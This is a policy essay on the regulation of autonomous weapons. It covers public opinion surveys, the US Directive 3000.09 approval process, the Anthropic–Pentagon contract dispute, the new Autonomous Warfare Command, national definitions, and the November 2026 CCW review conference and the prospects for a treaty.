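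People's general opinions about AI best predicted their support for its military use. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses overall, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted overall support, but it did predict lower support for the autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology that its rivals are developing, but the survey can't show whether that is the reason.

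The survey's wording and sample limit what it shows about human control. The autonomous lethal item describes a "defense system", and the researchers expect that an offensive weapon would meet more opposition from people with moral objections. The items in each row differ in task as well as degree of autonomy, so lower support for one may partly reflect what it does. "Enemy units" could mean drones, tanks or soldiers, and the dignity argument applies very differently to each. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have direct experience of these weapons or of wars fought with them.

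Public opinion can show which policies a democratic government could defend to its voters, and it may also have some legal relevance. Under the Martens clause, a long-standing provision of humanitarian law, people in situations that treaties don't cover remain protected by principles that include the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite the clause against autonomous weapons. The survey results give them only modest support, because most countries' average ratings of a fully autonomous lethal system were above the midpoint. But that system ranked last in every country surveyed, which shows that people do care whether a human is involved.

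Opinion surveys can't establish how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a lorry, or whether an operator had enough information to judge an attack. Majority approval can't settle whether killing by machine violates the victim's dignity either, since majorities have approved of many practices that later generations condemned. The people most likely to die in such attacks usually live in another country, and the attacking state's voters don't represent them.

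## What states have agreed and where they disagree

Governments have written rules on autonomous weapons for their own forces much faster than they have agreed on shared ones. The most detailed public rules are American, and they mainly specify who must approve a weapon, when, and on what evidence.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

Under the Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

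In the first round, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or stop or request the operator's input. In the second round, they need results from realistic tests, a completed legal review, adequate training for operators, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

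Four groups of weapons skip this senior review.

| Exempt weapons | Main condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | They have no mode intended for autonomous use | A drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator marked |
| Supervised defences of bases and crewed ships or vehicles | They select only objects, against sudden or saturating attacks | A warship's close-in gun |
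| Supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations | They select only objects | A gun that protects a robot boat |
| Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects | They follow the separate policy on non-lethal weapons | A jammer, if it counts as a weapon |

Weapons exempt from senior approval still go through testing and legal review. The exemption depends on how people use the weapon, so a commander who wanted to use a base's automatic gun against lorries passing outside would first need that approval.

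A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Retraining a drone's recognition software to work in a city instead of a desert, which Scaleout says it can do within a day, would probably require a new review, though the department decides what counts as substantial.

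Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, test under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and check that safety features still work after software changes. The directive contains no maximum error rate, but it requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum reliability thresholds. Its standard for reducing unintended attacks is "acceptable levels" rather than the lowest possible level.

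The directive doesn't ban anything outright. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 text, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Even a weapon that selects people as targets could be approved, although it couldn't use the exemptions for supervised defences. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules, which are in a different section, but it removes the review at which senior officials would check the test results.

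It is not known how often the review has stopped a weapon. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019, seven years after the first version, no weapon had needed to go through it. Tan found no report that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement that it hasn't.

Congress has added some outside oversight through reporting requirements, which do not give it a vote on individual weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists a requirement to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and another to report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a later provision on notification of waivers.

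### The revision due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department until 3 September to update the directive. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. The defence committees could have received notice of a change before the public did.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A revision could serve both aims or advance one at the expense of the other. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how the department would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

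Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a Pentagon AI memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The organisation campaigns for a treaty. Its cautious wording is justified because the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as part of the directive in April, and a memo that omits a rule doesn't necessarily cancel it.

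Official reassurances can overstate what the policy requires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official as saying that a human is "always in the loop". That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover decision-support software such as Maven, which it now excludes when a person approves each target.

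### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The limits on military AI also depend on contracts. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked the companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected that present frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

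The government was concerned about who sets the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's questions about how the department was using Claude led officials to fear that the company might try to restrict that use. NSPM-11 later turned this concern into policy, requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on.

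On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April, an appeals court refused the company's request for a stay, which the Congressional Research Service interprets as undoing the injunction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented" and "coercive".

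Both positions have merit. A commander can't base plans on software that a supplier may switch off during a war, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But "lawful" is a weak limit, because American policy lets officials approve autonomous weapons and no statute sets a reliability standard for the models inside them. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model fails.

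The dispute was also about a possible future use. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to have put Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's exclusion wouldn't have affected Maven, where a person approves each target. A contract that bans only "fully autonomous" weapons lets the customer decide how thorough that approval must be.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

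On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters for uncrewed and autonomous forces. It would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each armed service would also set up a component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

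*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

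The approved mission is to build uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive targets with cheap weapons. The published wording doesn't mention human judgment. Under the current directive, the new commander would still have the same duty as any other to keep exempt weapons within their approved uses. A single headquarters could make that duty easier to enforce, but it would also have to get large numbers of drones into service fast. Funding adds to the pressure. CSIS reports that the group that now coordinates the Pentagon's autonomous weapons began with $225 million, and that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for 2027.

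### Declared policies and narrow definitions

Other governments say that people will stay in control, but some define autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost nothing in service qualifies.

In 2017, British military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent and direction. No machine at the time understood a commander's intent, so the defence ministry could promise never to develop fully autonomous weapons and still keep every weapon it owned. Later British policy relies less on that definition. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a commitment to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". It also quotes a 2024 rulebook that refers to appropriate human oversight. These standards can apply to existing weapons, but neither phrase specifies a time limit or an error rate.

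China's 2018 working paper for the UN talks defined the weapons at issue by five features. They are lethal, operate without human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once they start, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China said that year it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. But a designer could keep a weapon outside the definition by adding a stop button. Harpy also falls outside it, because it picks out particular radar signals and doesn't learn.

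Russia's papers define an autonomous weapon as an uncrewed system "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator. This definition excludes one-way attack drones if they count as ordnance, even those that choose their own targets. It also excludes any weapon for which an operator sets a search area, if setting the area counts as involvement. The Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia could fall outside the definition for both reasons.

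Israel has argued in the talks that existing humanitarian law is enough and that the right degree of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. Ukraine's public commitments are more limited. Like Israel, it has endorsed a US-led political declaration from 2023, which calls for legal reviews, testing, trained personnel and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't prohibit any weapon.

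### From expert meetings to a draft

The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They began informal meetings in 2014 and, at the end of 2016, created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, the main early product of their talks on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should assess the risks and review new weapons. States should also avoid describing machines as if they were human and avoid hampering peaceful technology. The principles don't require states to give up any weapon, which helps explain why every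 party could accept them.

In 2023 the group received a more specific task, to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair then circulated a series of drafts known as the rolling text. The 2025 drafts combined prohibitions with requirements for human judgement and control, including limits on targets, area and duration. That September, 42 states said in a joint statement that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the group adopted a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes as heavily watered down.

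The UN General Assembly took up the subject in parallel. Its resolutions pass by majority vote and don't bind states.

| Resolution | Adopted | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, and the next one arranged consultations in New York. Russia voted against both, and against a third resolution. The United States supported the first and opposed the third. Voting for more talks doesn't commit a government to joining a treaty, so fewer governments would accept binding limits than the vote totals suggest.

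### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting others

Most treaty proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons completely and allow the rest under conditions. This avoids treating a ship's missile defence like a drone that finds and attacks people, but it leaves governments to argue about which weapons belong in each category.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the others by type of target, place, duration and scale, and require effective supervision. In 2023, a group of states including the United States and Britain submitted a narrower proposal, which centred on prohibiting weapons that could never comply with existing law, such as those that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. That prohibition would repeat an existing ban.

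The ICRC's proposal would prohibit a drone that targets people by recognising enemy uniforms, even if it recognised them almost perfectly. The narrower proposal would let a commander use that drone wherever it was accurate enough to comply with the law. Both proposals would restrict a drone that targets only tanks, but the ICRC's restrictions would be stricter. The number of weapons a treaty prohibits therefore depends mostly on whether states accept a ban on targeting people.

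### What the November conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Early in the week, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold traces how the wording changed.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
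| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Overnight | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

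The last version became the mandate. Jurist reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after it is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text omits both. The second objection is odd because the convention's full title refers to "prohibitions or restrictions".

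The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted it five years later. Unlike that committee, which knew from the start that it was drafting a convention, the CCW group doesn't know what its text will become.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". It is one compared with the old mandate, because the group can now draft an instrument rather than just its elements. Campaigners call it a failure because it falls short of the protocol that most states wanted. The ICRC also regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

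Several accounts of the conference come from people who want a treaty. Løvold, for example, works for Lex International, which supports one. The most quoted count of supporters, 98 states, comes from the campaign Stop Killer Robots and includes both states that support a binding instrument and states that are only open to negotiating one. Readers can check the changes in wording against the conference documents, but reports of Russia's private intentions, some of which come from corridor conversations, are much less certain.

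### The case against a treaty, and the case for one

The United States has long argued for flexible rules and, according to Jurist, preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the United States deliberately left the appropriate level of human judgment vague, because that level changes with the weapon and its surroundings. In a paper for the 2018 talks, the United States added that autonomous functions could protect civilians, for example by making munitions more accurate or by disabling them if they miss their target. A treaty written too broadly could discourage those improvements.

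The United States also distrusts its rivals, which NSPM-11 accuses of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A government that believes this has reason to fear that a treaty would restrain it but not its rivals.

Russia argued at the conference that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technology. In a 2024 working paper, it had insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and keep to consensus. Russia has also argued in its papers that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

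Treaty supporters, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, reply that states didn't write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. They argue that with written limits on targets, area and duration, commanders and engineers would know what those laws require of them. They also argue that the weapons are already in use, so with each year of talks, the way militaries use them settles questions that governments haven't answered.

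The opponents are right that a treaty without the main military powers would leave many of the most capable weapons unregulated. Their claim that existing law is sufficient is a weaker reason to refuse negotiations, because one proposed compromise would mostly have "clarified" or "codified" that law and added rules only "where necessary". A state that already meets its obligations would lose little by writing them down, unless it expects to disagree with other states about what they require.

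### Jamming and defences against uncrewed objects

The 2025 rolling text characterised an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A jammer meets that description only if states regard it as a weapon and its transmission as an engagement. The word "lethal" in the group's title suggests that jammers don't qualify, so a treaty might not cover them.

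A ship's automatic gun fits the description better, since a missile is also a target. Such guns would then be covered by the definition and legal because they satisfied the restrictions. This seems better than leaving them out of the definition, because the limits would apply wherever a navy used them. If states instead read "lethal" as covering only weapons aimed at people, defences against drones would fall outside the treaty, even when used over a city.

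The CCW's 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but allows lasers used against optical equipment, even if they blind someone incidentally. An autonomous weapons protocol could likewise restrict attacks on sensors and uncrewed objects less than attacks on people, which the November mandate neither requires nor rules out.

### What inspectors could check

Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because a single software setting can determine whether a drone needs an operator's approval to attack. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although operators make the final decision to attack. An inspector would find the same wings, camera and computer either way. If software elsewhere directs the drone, an inspector who examines only the drone could miss how the decision to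 strike is made.

Past cases show how hard it is to establish whether a weapon chose its own targets. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned more because the wrecked computers weren't encrypted, but an army that expects inspections can easily encrypt its computers.

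| Possible rule | What investigators could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous attacks on people | The types of object that recovered software can select | An update installed after an inspection |
| Limits on area and duration | Mission files and built-in timers | Files that the explosion destroyed |
| A person selects each target | Tamper-resistant records of operators' choices | How carefully the operator looked |
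| An operator can stop the attack | A demonstration on sample weapons | Jamming, or orders not to use the command |

Records could show whether an operator selected a target, but armies will hesitate to share them because they also reveal tactics. A state could keep the records sealed and open them only after a disputed attack. Inspectors could also compare a digital fingerprint of a weapon's program with that of the reviewed version. The comparison would reveal changed code, but it would reveal changed settings only if the fingerprint covered them too.

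Investigators could discover a general practice without examining every attack. If 5% of a force's strikes used a prohibited mode and investigators could reconstruct 20 strikes chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 strikes it would be 92%. However, the wreckage investigators recover isn't a random sample, and a single violation might result from a fault or a rogue unit rather than a policy.

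The CCW has no inspectorate to check compliance, but rules can still influence what states buy and export and how they train their armies. That influence is strongest where courts, legislators and journalists can compare practice with the rules, so the American worry that rules would restrain some states more than others has some force. Limits on area, duration and targets give investigators something definite to check, which a bare requirement for "meaningful human control" does not.

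### Three routes to a treaty

The CCW's main advantage is that the United States, Russia, China and Israel all take part. Its protocols bind only the states that accept them, but adopting one requires consensus, so a state can block a protocol even though it would be free not to join. Under the November mandate, opponents can block the expert group's text and, later, its conversion into a protocol.

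The General Assembly could vote to start negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Its 2017 negotiations also produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that owns such weapons has joined. An autonomous weapons treaty could follow either precedent. It would attract more military powers if it restricted most autonomous weapons and banned few, but that would disappoint campaigners.

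Like-minded governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could move quickly and write strict rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, although it helped make mines less acceptable even to some states outside it. Such commitments can also weaken when a threat grows. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the mine treaty.

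Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW. That is probably right if the goal is binding rules before 2028, and governments can start elsewhere while the expert group continues. A treaty reached that way could settle definitions and limits for its members and give other states a text to copy. It would do much less for people in Ukraine, because Russia would almost certainly refuse to join and Ukraine would have little reason to accept limits that Russia had rejected.
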